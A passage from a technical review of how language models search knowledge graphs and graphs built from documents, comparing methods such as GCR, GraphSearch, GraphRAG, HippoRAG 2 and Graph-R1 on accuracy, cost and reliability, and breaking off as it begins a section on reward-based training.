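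Most of GCR's accuracy comes from training a model to find relevant paths. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote paths under the constraint without fine-tuning, every path existed in the graph, but ChatGPT answered only 28.3% of WebQSP questions correctly using those paths, compared with 59.3% without a graph. After Llama was fine-tuned on about 210,000 examples of questions with useful paths, ChatGPT's accuracy rose to nearly 93%. With Qwen2-0.5B, a far smaller model, the same training gave 87.5%.

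DoG's results are similar. Gemma's invalid triples disappeared under the constraint, but its triple F1 on the longer questions barely changed, which suggests that it mostly replaced invalid triples with valid ones that were no more useful. Better selection of triples had a larger effect than the constraint, which had added only 3.4 points to Llama-3.1-8B's score on CWQ. That score rose from 76.1% to 84.7% when DoG received a small subgraph from GNN-RAG's retriever, which had been trained on CWQ.

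The same gap appears in simpler tasks without a graph. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) tested models that had to choose a label from a fixed list. When a prefix tree restricted its output, Qwen3-1.7B always gave a valid label on Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries sorted by topic, but only 24.8% of its answers were correct.

The check also can't detect a false triple. If the graph wrongly gave Seattle as the capital of Washington, the tree would contain Seattle and leave out Olympia, and the model could not write the correct path even if it would otherwise have answered Olympia. The risk was higher in DoG's tests on 2WikiMultihop, because the language model Gemma-2-9B had extracted those graphs from short passages. Luo and colleagues define "zero hallucination" as paths that are fully grounded in the graph, and acknowledge that errors in the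 graph can let a false path pass.

Some systems guarantee less, such as *NaviGATE* (2026), which predicts facts in graphs that include media other than text. It builds its tree from entity names alone, so the model can't name an entity that the graph lacks, but the tree doesn't check any links.

### What the restriction costs

GCR's tree is small and quick to build when paths are short. On WebQSP, building it took about 0.28 seconds per question, including the time to find the topic entity, and the average two-hop tree took up half a megabyte. But the number of paths can grow quickly with length. If every entity had 100 links, a topic entity would have 10,000 two-hop paths and a million three-hop ones. Longer paths also gave the model more chances to make mistakes. On WebQSP, where most questions are simple, accuracy peaked at two hops and fell at three and four.

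The two-hop limit is a problem for harder questions. GCR also used it on CWQ, so its tree for the apple-tree question would stop at Washington, and one of the two models would have to supply Olympia from memory. GCR's F1 on CWQ was 62.4% for two-hop questions and 43.8% for questions with three or more hops.

DoG sets no such limit on its chains, but the graph has to fit in the prompt. For WebQSP and CWQ, the researchers kept only the 120 triples whose wording was most similar to the question, which could exclude a necessary link if its name was unlike the question's wording. Rebuilding the tree after each triple also makes DoG slower than ordinary step-by-step prompting.

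Both methods must read and change the model's token probabilities at every step. Researchers can do this with a model they run themselves, but companies that sell access to their models over the internet generally do not allow it. GCR therefore applies the constraint to an open 8-billion-parameter model and sends the resulting paths to ChatGPT. The strongest closed models can use paths produced this way, but they cannot generate constrained paths themselves unless their developers build in the constraint.

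Changing the probabilities takes some computing time too. *GRAFT* (2026), a system that uses a prefix tree to search scientific papers, must process all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary at each step, even if the tree allows only two. According to *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026), simple implementations that follow the tree from node to node cause severe delays on the specialised chips that run language models. GCR was still fairly quick in its own tests, taking 3.6 seconds per WebQSP question, compared with 16.1 for Think-on-Graph and 1.5 for GNN-RAG.

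The constraint also does not apply to the final answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, point out that GCR constrains neither the proposed answers nor the step that combines them. ChatGPT can read ten paths that exist in the graph and then give an answer that appears in none of them. In DoG, a single model writes both the chain and the answer, but only the chain is constrained. When the graph held no plausible answer, the models fell back on their own knowledge, and Li and colleagues therefore removed those questions from the test.

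## Searching graphs whose nodes carry text

The nodes of a text-attributed graph are documents, such as papers, product pages or posts. Researchers usually ask a model to predict something the graph does not state, such as which field a paper belongs to. The model can't follow a path to the answer, as it could in a knowledge graph that lists Olympia as the capital of Washington, so it has to weigh the evidence in nearby documents.

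### Predicting labels and links

In node classification, a model picks a category for a node from a fixed list, such as a field for a paper or a department for a product. In link prediction, the model judges whether two nodes are linked, for example whether one paper cites another. The test is fair only if the link in question is hidden from the search tool. Researchers call the node they are asking about the anchor.

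The anchor's own text is sometimes enough to identify its category. When it isn't, the neighbours can help, because linked nodes often belong to the same category. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) puts the strength of this tendency at 83% for Cora, a small graph of research papers, but only 12% for a graph of web pages from Cornell University.

Neighbours give weaker support than triples. If four papers that cite the anchor are about databases, the anchor is probably about databases too, but it could be a statistics paper that database researchers find useful. Evidence coverage is also hard to define here, because no particular set of links is necessary for the answer.

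Link prediction can come closer to looking up a fact. *AgentGL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a graph of Reddit posts, in which the model must decide whether a post about a falcon in Rajasthan is linked to one about a lark in Gujarat. The model searches for neighbours the posts share, finds five posts about birds in Gujarat, and correctly answers that the two are linked. In this graph, a post's neighbours are other posts by the same author. If all of an author's posts are linked to each other, a single shared neighbour proves the answer. In a citation graph it would only be a hint, since two papers can cite the same work without citing each other.

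### Where to look and what to look for

Searching only the text of the nodes, much as Search-o1 searches the web, misses the information in the links between them. *GraphSearch* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a query that begins "Papers citing Outperforming the Gibbs sampler". A text search treats "citing" as another keyword and returns papers with wording similar to the query, whether or not they cite the paper, because the citations are in the links.

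Their system, GraphSearch, dates from January 2026 and is unrelated to a document-search system of the same name. The model writes where to look separately from what to look for. The query about the Gibbs sampler becomes:

`mode=local, hop=1, query="Markov chain sampling Gibbs sampler"`

The software uses the first part to collect candidate nodes and the rest to rank them. There are three scopes:

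- Local covers the nodes within one or two hops of the anchor.
- Global covers nodes anywhere in the graph that score highly on personalised PageRank. This method simulates a walker who follows random links but keeps jumping back to the anchor, and it favours the nodes that the walker visits most.
- Attribute covers nodes whose text resembles the anchor's, whether or not any links connect them.

The software can also combine scopes, and it defaults to direct neighbours if the model specifies a scope that doesn't exist. The published prompt for product graphs offers only the local and global scopes, so it is unclear how much the attribute scope contributed to the results.

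The query has no field for the direction of a link, so "papers citing X" becomes "neighbours of X", which in a citation graph normally includes the papers X cites. This hardly matters for guessing a paper's subject, but it would be a serious flaw for someone who wanted to know which papers cite it.

GraphSearch has two modes. In the flexible mode, GraphSearch-F, the model chooses a scope for each search. The prompt advises it to start with direct neighbours if the anchor's text gives little information, go to two hops if the case is still unclear, and search globally if the anchor has very few links or its neighbours conflict. In the recursive mode, GraphSearch-R, the model writes only the search words. The first search covers the anchor's direct neighbours, and each later search goes one hop further, with global nodes added to fill any shortfall where links are sparse. In both modes, a search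 returns the text of the three best candidates, and the model then decides whether to search again or answer.

### Ranking the candidates

Nodes in the Reddit graph have 87 links on average, so the choice of three matters. GraphSearch gives each candidate this score:

score = α · sim(candidate, anchor) + (1 − α) · sim(candidate, query)

Here sim measures how similar two texts are, after a program has converted each one into a list of numbers. The weight α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that candidate A closely resembles the anchor paper but has little to do with the query, while candidate B fits both fairly well:

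| Candidate | Similarity to anchor | Similarity to query | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.725 |

A ranks first at α = 1, where only the anchor counts. B ranks first at α = 0.5, and their order switches at about α = 0.78.

Both terms of the score compare texts, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a balance between structure and meaning. The links only determine which nodes become candidates. Being a direct neighbour rather than two hops away does not raise a candidate's score.

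At α = 1, the query's wording has no effect on the ranking. In the recursive mode, the model doesn't choose the scope either, so nothing it writes affects which nodes come back, and it effectively decides only whether to keep searching. Yet with Qwen2.5-32B, GraphSearch-R scored best at α = 1 on five of six graphs. The differences were small, but they suggest that the model's search words contributed little.

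AgentGL, a successor from the same group, learns to search through reinforcement learning, and its results suggest the opposite. Giving the query and the anchor equal weight beat using the anchor alone by 1.8 to 2.9 points on three graphs. Training may have taught the model to write more useful queries.

### What graph search added

Liu and colleagues tested GraphSearch on six graphs without training it on any of them. Products, Sports and Computers link Amazon products that customers tend to buy together. Reddit links posts, and PubMed and Cora link papers by citation. The table shows the share of nodes that Qwen2.5-32B classified correctly. GraphICL, a 2025 method, pastes a fixed selection of neighbours into the prompt instead of searching, and its column shows results for the best of many templates.

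| Graph (nodes, categories) | No search | Search-o1 | GraphICL | GraphSearch-R | GraphSearch-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products (54,025, 47) | 70.1% | 68.1% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| Sports (173,055, 13) | 52.9% | 59.7% | 59.6% | 61.9% | 59.8% |
| Computers (87,229, 10) | 57.3% | 60.9% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 69.9% |
| Reddit (13,037, 20) | 58.8% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
| PubMed (19,717, 3) | 86.6% | 89.1% | 91.0% | 90.4% | 89.8% |
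| Cora (2,708, 7) | 65.7% | 63.5% | 68.5% | 65.9% | 67.5% |

GraphSearch-F improved most clearly over plain text search on Computers, where it gained 9 points. With DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, it gained 10 points on Computers (from 64.9% to 75.1%) and 7 on Reddit (from 74.7% to 81.7%). A separate test suggests that much of this gain came from the scope. The researchers ranked candidates by the query alone and varied only whether the query specified a scope. Adding one raised accuracy on every graph, including by 8.2 points on Computers.

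GraphSearch gains almost nothing on PubMed. The dataset's three categories are kinds of diabetes research, and a paper's own text usually makes clear which one it belongs to. With DeepSeek-R1, both modes scored slightly lower there than Search-o1 (89.8% and 89.5%, against 90.3%). GraphSearch-F also scored lower than Search-o1 on Products when it ran on a 7-billion-parameter model (62.6% against 65.3%).

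Plain search sometimes did worse than no search. With Qwen2.5-32B, Search-o1 scored about 2 points below the unaided model on both Products and Cora. With Qwen2.5-72B, it also fell short on Computers, by 0.3 points. A likely reason is that text search finds nodes that share words with the anchor but belong to other categories.

The comparison with GraphICL is much closer. Averaged over the six graphs, GraphSearch-F scored 71.0% and GraphICL 70.5%. Both figures somewhat overstate performance, because GraphICL's is for its best template and GraphSearch-F's uses the best of three values of α for each graph. Someone with a new, unlabelled graph couldn't tell which value was best. With α fixed at 0.5, GraphSearch-F averages 70.0% and falls just below Search-o1 on Sports, although it still leads by 8 points on Computers. AgentGL's tests used 1,000 nodes per graph, so chance alone could easily produce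 differences of a point or two.

Training on the graph itself still helps sometimes. A standard graph neural network trained on some of each graph's labels reached 74.5% on Products and 70.2% on Sports, ahead of GraphSearch with Qwen2.5-32B, but only 59.1% on Computers.

Restricting the scope also made each search about three times as fast on average, because the software had fewer nodes to compare. The amount of text the model processed stayed about the same.

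Liu and colleagues report that GraphSearch also beat the other untrained methods at link prediction on Reddit, Products and Computers. AgentGL's tests indicate how much better a trained system can do. On Amazon products, Search-o1 with Qwen2.5-7B judged 73.9% of pairs correctly, Search-R1 89.1% and AgentGL up to 97.4%. All three could search only the graph's nodes. Sun and colleagues point out that Search-o1 and Search-R1 might simply have found the answer if they had searched the open web.

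### Text, links and known labels

Neighbours could help through their text, the pattern of links or their categories. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) compared prompts that described the link structure with prompts that left it out. The prompts without structure consistently did as well or better, even when the only text for each node was a title. GraphSearch is consistent with this result, since links help select the model's input but that input is mostly text.

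*A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) found that language models trained on node text alone came close to models that also received the graph on Computers and on a graph of computer science papers. Graph structure mattered more on Cora. GraphSearch seems to show the reverse pattern, with the largest improvement on Computers and only a small one on Cora. The difference may be due to training. The text of an Amazon node can be just a customer's complaints, and a model trained on labelled examples can learn which category such complaints usually belong to. An untrained model may need the neighbouring nodes to work out what the product is.

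Known categories can be more useful than text. Finkelshtein and colleagues gave o4-mini the text of an anchor's direct neighbours along with any known categories. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 81.9% on Cora, but only from 89.2% to 91.3% on PubMed. A simple program that ignored text and spread known categories along the links scored 76.6% on Cora. GraphSearch returns only the neighbours' text, so it can't benefit from known categories.

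The study also shows that searching can do worse than pasting neighbours into the prompt. When o4-mini had to fetch neighbours, texts and categories with separate tools, it scored 74.0% on Cora, compared with 81.9% when the neighbours were pasted in. When it could write short programs to query the graph, it reached 85.2%. On the Cornell web pages, where linked pages usually belong to different categories, it scored 91.3% with the tools and 81.4% with pasted neighbours.

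Pasting a graph into the prompt can also exceed the length limit, as happened to Finkelshtein and colleagues with two-hop neighbourhoods that had long product descriptions. Even when a graph fits, a model may not be able to use it, as o4-mini's results in the GraphWalk tests showed. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar decline on exact problems such as finding shortest paths, where Qwen2.5-72B's exact match score fell from 31.7% on graphs of 10 nodes to 0.5% on graphs of 10,000. Using GraphSearch-R to read only a few nodes at a time, the same model correctly labelled 72.0% of nodes in the Sports graph, which has more than 170,000 nodes, although labelling is a very different task.

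### Adding Wikipedia

If neighbours help by supplying context, an encyclopedia might do the same. Yu, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHREACT*, tested this with Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. Their system, GraphReAct, follows a fixed sequence:

1. The model writes a first thought about the anchor.
2. The software fetches four nearby nodes and four nodes with similar content, and the model summarises each group.
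3. Over the next few steps, the model adds new thoughts and condenses what it has gathered.
4. The model picks a category.

GraphReAct is only partly a search-augmented reasoning model, because the model doesn't decide when or where to search. In the Wikipedia test, the model named a topic in up to five words, and the software added passages from up to six matching pages. The version of Cora in this table has 70 categories, which makes it much harder than the one in the GraphSearch tests. Children and History are graphs of books on Amazon.

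| Graph | Nothing retrieved | Wikipedia only | GraphReAct | GraphReAct with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.8% | 25.3% | 27.3% | 26.9% |
| Children | 27.0% | 22.5% | 29.4% | 28.2% |
| History | 56.8% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| Sports | 40.4% | 42.7% | 48.3% | 47.9% |

Adding Wikipedia to GraphReAct lowered accuracy on all four graphs, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The drops are too small to show real harm, but Wikipedia clearly didn't help. For books, retrieving only from Wikipedia gave worse results than retrieving nothing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant material, which is plausible because an article about fairies is little help in predicting which category Amazon would give a book about one. The result may not hold for stronger models, which can handle longer prompts and ignore more irrelevant text. It also doesn't apply to the open web, where a shop's own page might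 list the product's category.

GraphReAct scored 81.9% on PubMed, below the 84.8% scored by TEA-GLM, the system it builds on. Yu and colleagues suggest that graph retrieval blurred the distinctions between categories by bringing in neighbouring papers about related types of diabetes.

### A right label can hide a false statement

Liu and colleagues present search as a way to reduce hallucinations, but their experiments measure accuracy, speed and the amount of text processed. GraphSearch's higher accuracy means it gave fewer wrong labels, but doesn't show that the model made fewer false statements while reasoning. Measuring hallucination would require checking the statements in each trajectory against the nodes the model retrieved.

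Some papers on node classification report a hallucination rate, but they define hallucination narrowly. *When Do LLMs Help With Node Classification?* (2025) counts answers that software can't interpret or that name a category not on the list of allowed categories. *LLMs as Zero-shot Graph Learners* (2024), which introduced TEA-GLM, reports the share of answers that are on the list. For a graph of photography products, 99.2% of TEA-GLM's answers were on the list, but only 49.7% were correct.

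A sample prompt from GraphReAct shows how errors can build up before the final answer. The anchor is a children's book called *Amber: The Orange Fairy*. The instructions require a category from a list of 24, but when the model summarises the neighbours, it suggests "Children's Books", which is not on the list. It then mentions humorous stories in its summary of similar nodes, and in its next thought it attributes humour to the fairy book itself, although nothing in the book's title or description mentions it. Both mistakes remain in the condensed text that the model reads before answering. An accuracy score would not reflect them if the model then picked the right category.

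## Building a graph from documents and searching it

Reports and manuals usually don't come with a graph to search. A language model can build one from the text, but its mistakes then become part of the evidence. Microsoft's GraphRAG, from April 2024, set the pattern for this approach. HippoRAG 2, released in February 2025 by a group led from Ohio State University, builds a similar graph but uses it quite differently.

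### From a passage to a graph

Take this invented passage:

> Elena Marsh ran the Calder shipyard from 1998 until 2006, when Tomas Reed took over. The yard launched the ferry *Corrigan* in 2004.

A user asks who ran the shipyard when it launched the *Corrigan*. The answer is Elena Marsh, but finding it means comparing dates.

Both systems first split the documents into chunks short enough for a model to process in one call. This can separate a word from what it refers to. If a chunk started at the second sentence, it would contain "the yard" but not the yard's name, and the model might attach the ferry to another shipyard or leave it out.

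Next, a language model extracts the entities and relations. HippoRAG 2 asks for triples, with no fixed list of relations, and might get these:

- (Elena Marsh, ran, Calder shipyard)
- (Tomas Reed, ran, Calder shipyard)
- (Calder shipyard, launched, *Corrigan*)

All three are true, but they omit the dates. GraphRAG also has the model write a short description of each entity and relation, which can preserve the dates if the model includes them. Either system can also store an invented relation. For example, a model might turn "took over" into (Tomas Reed, ousted, Elena Marsh).

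The software then has to work out which names refer to the same thing. The original GraphRAG combined entities whose names matched exactly. If another document mentioned a harbour pilot called Tomas Reed, GraphRAG would merge the two men but treat "T. Reed" as someone else. HippoRAG 2 keeps different names separate but links any two that a text-similarity program rates as close enough. This helps a search get from "T. Reed" to "Tomas Reed", but it can also link different people. *GTA-RAG* (2026) describes a later system that builds its graph in much the same way. Its graph for the 2WikiMultihop benchmark has about 207,000 similarity links and only 112,000 relations that a model extracted from the text.

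GraphRAG then groups entities that have many links between them into clusters, at several levels of detail, and uses a model to write a summary of each cluster. Instead of summaries, HippoRAG 2 adds the original passages to the graph as nodes and links each one to the entities it mentions.

Suppose GraphRAG's model writes in a summary, "The Calder shipyard, led by Tomas Reed, launched the ferry *Corrigan*." The sentence combines two true triples, but most readers would take it to mean that Reed led the shipyard when it launched the ferry.

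GraphRAG's local search collects the relations, summaries and source text around entities that resemble the question. Its global search, designed for broad questions about a whole collection, gets partial answers from many cluster summaries and combines them. If the model reads only the summary above, it will answer "Tomas Reed", which is false even though it follows from everything the model retrieved.

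HippoRAG 2 compares the question with its triples and has a model discard the irrelevant ones. It then runs personalised PageRank from the entities that remain and returns the highest-ranked passages. The answering model therefore reads the original sentences, including the dates, and can work out that Marsh was in charge. A bad triple can still steer the search away from the right passage, but the answering model never reads that triple as evidence. In GraphRAG, an extraction error can go directly into the prompt.

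The main comparisons of these systems don't count false triples, so it is hard to say how often extraction goes wrong. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured graph quality by the number of nodes, the number of links, the average number of links per node and how tightly neighbours cluster together. An invented relation would raise the number of links, and merging two people into one would usually raise the average per node. HippoRAG 2 did far better than GraphRAG on these measures, with 8.75 links per node against 1.48 on a collection of novels, but they don't measure how many of the links are correct.

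### Graph-R1: searching an extracted graph repeatedly

GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2 both normally search once per question. *Graph-R1* (Luo, E and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to search an extracted graph over several turns. GPT-4o-mini first builds a hypergraph, in which each link can join any number of entities and carries text describing the fact. A single link could join Elena Marsh, the shipyard, 1998 and 2006. This makes dates and conditions more likely to be kept than in a set of triples, although GPT-4o-mini can still leave them out.

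The loop is much like Search-R1's, but the software handles each query differently:

1. It finds entities similar to those in the query and collects all the facts attached to them.
2. Separately, it finds facts whose text resembles the query.
3. It merges the two ranked lists and returns the best facts.

To merge the lists, the software gives each fact a score of

1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are its ranks in the two lists. A fact that is missing from a list gets nothing for it. This strongly favours first place. A fact ranked second in one list and fourth in the other scores 0.75, and loses to a fact that comes first in one list and does not appear in the other at all.

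To build Graph-R1, Luo, E and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and rewarded them for well-formed steps and correct answers. They tested the models on three sets of multi-hop questions (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihop and MuSiQue) and three sets whose questions mostly need a single fact (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). With 7 billion parameters, Graph-R1 had an average F1 of 57.8%, against 46.2% for Search-R1, which searches plain text. With 3 billion parameters, Graph-R1 scored 51.3% and Search-R1 scored 35.7%.

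Nearly all of the advantage came from multi-hop questions, where the 7B Graph-R1 averaged 58.0% and Search-R1 averaged 38.2%. On the simpler questions, Graph-R1 scored 57.7% and Search-R1 scored 54.2%.

The graph does not account for the whole difference. The researchers removed one part of the 7B system at a time and measured F1 on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihop:

| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Full Graph-R1 | 63.9% |
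| Without the graph | 53.9% |
| Without repeated searching | 45.9% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 17.8% |

Search-R1 averaged 46.1% on the same two sets, about 8 points below Graph-R1 without its graph. The graph added another 10 points to Graph-R1's score, less than the 18 points from repeated searching.

Training has such a large effect partly because F1 penalises long answers, which an untrained model tends to write. Without training, the 7B model's score on a separate rating of response quality fell only from 81.2 to 77.4, so it may often have given the right answer in too many words.

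E. Luo and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that graphs make a searching model more accurate. The argument assumes that the text is the graph with its links removed. In practice, the graph is extracted from the text, and extraction loses some of the information, such as the dates in the shipyard example. A graph can make facts easier to find, but it can't contain more true information than its source documents.

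When Graph-R1 used Qwen3-4B as its base model, it relied too much on its own reasoning. Qwen3-4B had already had extensive reinforcement learning. It started from a higher score than the older base models but seemed to level off slightly lower.

### When one search is all a system gets

A model that can look up Calder shipyard, read the result and then look up Elena Marsh is following links without a graph, so building one may be unnecessary. This section starts with systems that search only once, because a graph should help them most.

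Even there, the record is mixed. In the Graph-R1 tests with GPT-4o-mini, ordinary text retrieval had an average F1 of 32.1%, ahead of HippoRAG 2 (25.5%) and GraphRAG (24.9%). Xiang and colleagues suspected that existing benchmarks were a poor test of graphs, since their multi-hop questions often ask only for a few separate facts. They wrote 4,076 questions about two collections, pre-20th-century novels and American cancer treatment guidelines, and divided them into four types:

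- Fact retrieval questions ask for one detail, such as which region of France Mont St. Michel is in.
- Complex reasoning questions connect facts from different parts of a text.
- Summary questions ask about something like a character's role across a whole story.
- Creative questions ask for a retelling, such as a scene from a novel written as a newspaper article.

The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy here combines factual agreement with the reference answer (75% of the score) and similarity of meaning (25%). Plain text retrieval includes a reranking step, and the GraphRAG figures are for local search.

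| Question type | Novels: plain text | Novels: GraphRAG | Novels: HippoRAG 2 | Medical: plain text | Medical: GraphRAG | Medical: HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | 60.9 | 49.3 | 60.1 | 64.7 | 38.6 | 66.3 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 50.9 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 47.0 | 62.0 |
| Summary | 51.3 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 65.8 | 41.9 | 63.1 |
| Creative | 38.3 | 39.1 | 48.3 | 60.6 | 53.1 | 68.1 |

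Xiang and colleagues conclude that plain text is enough for simple facts and that graphs are better for complex tasks. Their results on novels fit this conclusion well. On the medical guidelines, however, GraphRAG did worse than plain text on every type of question, and HippoRAG 2 led by only 3 points on complex reasoning and trailed on summaries. So the choice of graph system matters, and the way the documents are organised probably does too, since a guideline puts related facts on the same page while a novel scatters them over hundreds.

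The questions may also have favoured graphs, because they came from chains of triples in a graph that GPT-4.1 extracted from each text. Facts that didn't fit into triples were less likely to become questions.

Retrieving more evidence did not always make answers more accurate. On complex questions about the novels, the original HippoRAG of 2024 retrieved 87.9% of the evidence, compared with 64.5% for plain text retrieval, but its answers were less accurate (38.5 against 42.9).

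### When the model can search again

Yang, Wu and colleagues designed *GraphSearch* (September 2025) to search a graph already extracted from documents, without any training. It shares only its name with the system for labelling nodes. The model breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for each in turn, using each answer to fill in the next question. It then drafts a chain of reasoning, checks it for gaps and runs more searches to fill them. In one example, the question is how often plague struck the place where the creator of *The Worship of Venus* died. The model has to identify the painter, then the city, before it can search for plagues there.

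The system searches the text with ordinary questions and the graph with incomplete triples. Using Qwen2.5-32B on MuSiQue, it raised the share of responses containing the right answer from 35.0% to 51.0% with a graph from LightRAG, and from 46.3% to 55.3% with one from PathRAG. Plain text retrieval with a single search scored 40.0%.

Yang and colleagues also found that when existing graph systems searched only once, the graph data they retrieved added little to the retrieved text. They blame shallow searching, which finds too few of the relevant entities and relations. A simpler explanation is that the text already contains the same facts. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare a system with a graph to one without, using the same repeated search in both.

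Fan, Xue and colleagues set out to do this in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (April 2026), combining several search methods with six ways of storing the documents: plain text and five graph or tree structures, including GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2. The table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B on the six question sets Graph-R1 used. A response counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, and "best graph" means whichever of the five structures did best on each set.

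| Search method | Simple: plain text | Simple: best graph | Multi-hop: plain text | Multi-hop: best graph | Multi-hop gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 45.8% | 46.3% | 25.2% | 52.4% | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 (prompted) | 40.8% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 46.9% | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch (prompted) | 54.4% | 59.5% | 33.0% | 64.6% | 31.6 |
| Search-R1 / Graph-R1 (trained) | 48.6% | 49.7% | 27.9% | 53.5% | 25.6 |

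Fan and colleagues conclude that repeated searching narrows the gap between plain text and graphs, especially after reinforcement learning, but that graphs are still better for multi-hop questions. The second claim is much better supported than the first. With Search-o1, the gap shrank because the graph version got worse while plain text hardly changed. With GraphSearch, the gap grew. Reinforcement learning reduced the gap by less than 2 points.

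The size of the gap is suspect, however, because the two methods didn't search the same documents. Plain text retrieval searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graphs came from the passages supplied with each benchmark's questions, a far smaller collection chosen to include the relevant ones. Finding relevant passages is easier when there are fewer irrelevant documents, with or without a graph.

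Two other comparisons suggest the same thing. On HotpotQA, Search-o1 found relevant documents about equally often with plain text (79.4%) and with HippoRAG 2 (80.3%), but it answered 33.7% of questions correctly with plain text and 42.4% with HippoRAG 2. Most of that difference must come from something other than finding the right documents, and the irrelevant text around them is a plausible cause. Search-R1 with a 7B model scored 35.8% on HotpotQA in this study. It scored 51.0% in the GTA-RAG tests, under a stricter exact-match rule, where the HotpotQA collection had fewer than 10,000 documents. Differences in training could also have contributed to that gap.

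Picking the best of five structures for each question set also slightly overstates how well the graphs perform. With Search-o1, Microsoft's GraphRAG did slightly worse than plain text on HotpotQA (32.7% against 33.8%). HippoRAG 2 was the best of the five in most tests.

### A fairer comparison

The cleanest test of the dispute is a small experiment in *GTA-RAG* (August 2026). The full system trains Qwen2.5-7B to search repeatedly, and each search returns some documents found through the graph and others found by text similarity. *GTA-RAG* also trains a version with only the text search, using the same model and amount of training.

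| Version | Exact match, multi-hop | F1, multi-hop | All needed documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph and text search | 49.7% | 59.4% | 74.1% |
| Text search only | 46.8% | 56.6% | 60.9% |

The graph raised accuracy by about 3 points, far less than the 26-point gap between the trained systems in Fan and colleagues' study. The gap in evidence found was larger, at 13 points, which matters to anyone who wants to check the answers. That figure is probably biased towards the graph, because GTA-RAG's questions with known evidence came from walks through it. The text-only model could also answer some questions without finding every document, either from memory or from partial evidence.

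The graph seems to add nothing on simple questions. Search-R1, which uses no graph, beat the full GTA-RAG by 56.8% to 52.9% on Natural Questions and by 51.3% to 50.4% on PopQA.

The sceptics are therefore right about questions that need one fact, but graphs do help when an intermediate fact leads to the answer. Repeated text searches may provide most of the same benefit over a single search, though a graph can still reach a document whose wording has little in common with the query. These short-answer benchmarks provide almost no evidence on broad questions about a whole collection, which GraphRAG was originally designed to answer.

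It is not clear whether stronger models will need graphs less. When Fan and colleagues replaced a 7B model with a 32B one, the average gap with Search-o1 fell from 7.8 to 7.2 points. The gap shrank on simple questions but grew on MuSiQue, from 19.8 to 23.4 points. Xiang and colleagues, who allowed one search, found that HippoRAG 2's lead over plain text on the medical questions rose from 1 point with a 3B model to 5 points with a 14B one.

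### What a graph costs

Plain text retrieval also needs an index, but it can be built without a language model reading the documents. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, GraphRAG had to process and write roughly 655,000 tokens to index one novel of about 56,000 tokens, nearly 12 times the book's length. HippoRAG 2 needed about 330,000.

Fan and colleagues report that indexing a million tokens with GPT-4o-mini costs $13.19 for GraphRAG and $2.85 for HippoRAG 2. Using different documents, Luo, E and colleagues report $3.35 for GraphRAG and $2.81 for Graph-R1. These are small sums for a company's manuals, especially if people will ask thousands of questions about them, but they add up for large collections. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia has about 21 million passages of 100 words each, or very roughly 3 billion tokens. At Fan and colleagues' rates, indexing it would cost about $8,600 with HippoRAG 2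 and $40,000 with GraphRAG. At the speed they measured, HippoRAG 2 would take around five months unless it ran on many machines at once.

Searching can also use many tokens. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, HippoRAG 2 used about 1,000 tokens per question, close to the roughly 900 for plain text. They give two inconsistent figures for GraphRAG's global search, 40,000 and 331,000, but even the lower one is over 40 times the figure for plain text.

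LinearRAG, one of the five structures in Fan and colleagues' study, saves money by extracting less. It identifies entities with a lightweight program and links them to the sentences and passages that mention them, without extracting relations or making paid calls to a language model. With Search-o1, it averaged 41.4% on the multi-hop questions, compared with 46.9% for HippoRAG 2. Its graph can't contain invented relations because it has no relations, but it can still represent two people with the same name as one entity.

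Another approach is to build the graph only after a question arrives. *Structure-Augmented Reasoning Generation* (Parekh, Jiang and Han, 2025) points out that indexing a large collection can take hours or days, and that many systems have to start again when the documents change. Its system, SARG, first runs an ordinary text search, then extracts a small graph from only the passages returned. The graph includes causes, requirements and sequences of events but leaves out static facts such as where someone was born, so it suits a question about why a price fell better than one about who ran a shipyard. Because SARG builds the graph from the search results, the graph can't lead the model to a passage that the search missed.

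## Training search with rewards for correct answers

A search tool is of little use to a model that doesn't know how to search. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, did worse on WebQSP with an unfamiliar tool than it did from memory. Researchers therefore train models to search, either by having them imitate good trajectories or by rewarding them for correct answers. The best results here come from imitation followed by rewards. The risk with rewards is that a model learns to do whatever earns them, even if that isn't good searching.

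### Imitation, then trial and reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example trajectories. For each word in an example, the software adjusts the model to make that word more likely, given everything before it. It usually skips the words in search results, as Search-R1's training does.

An example shows one way to reach an answer but may show little about recovering from a mistake. Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own attempts. Most of the systems in this section use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same question several times, and the software scores each attempt against the others:

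relative score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the apple-tree question, and a correct answer earns 1:

| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
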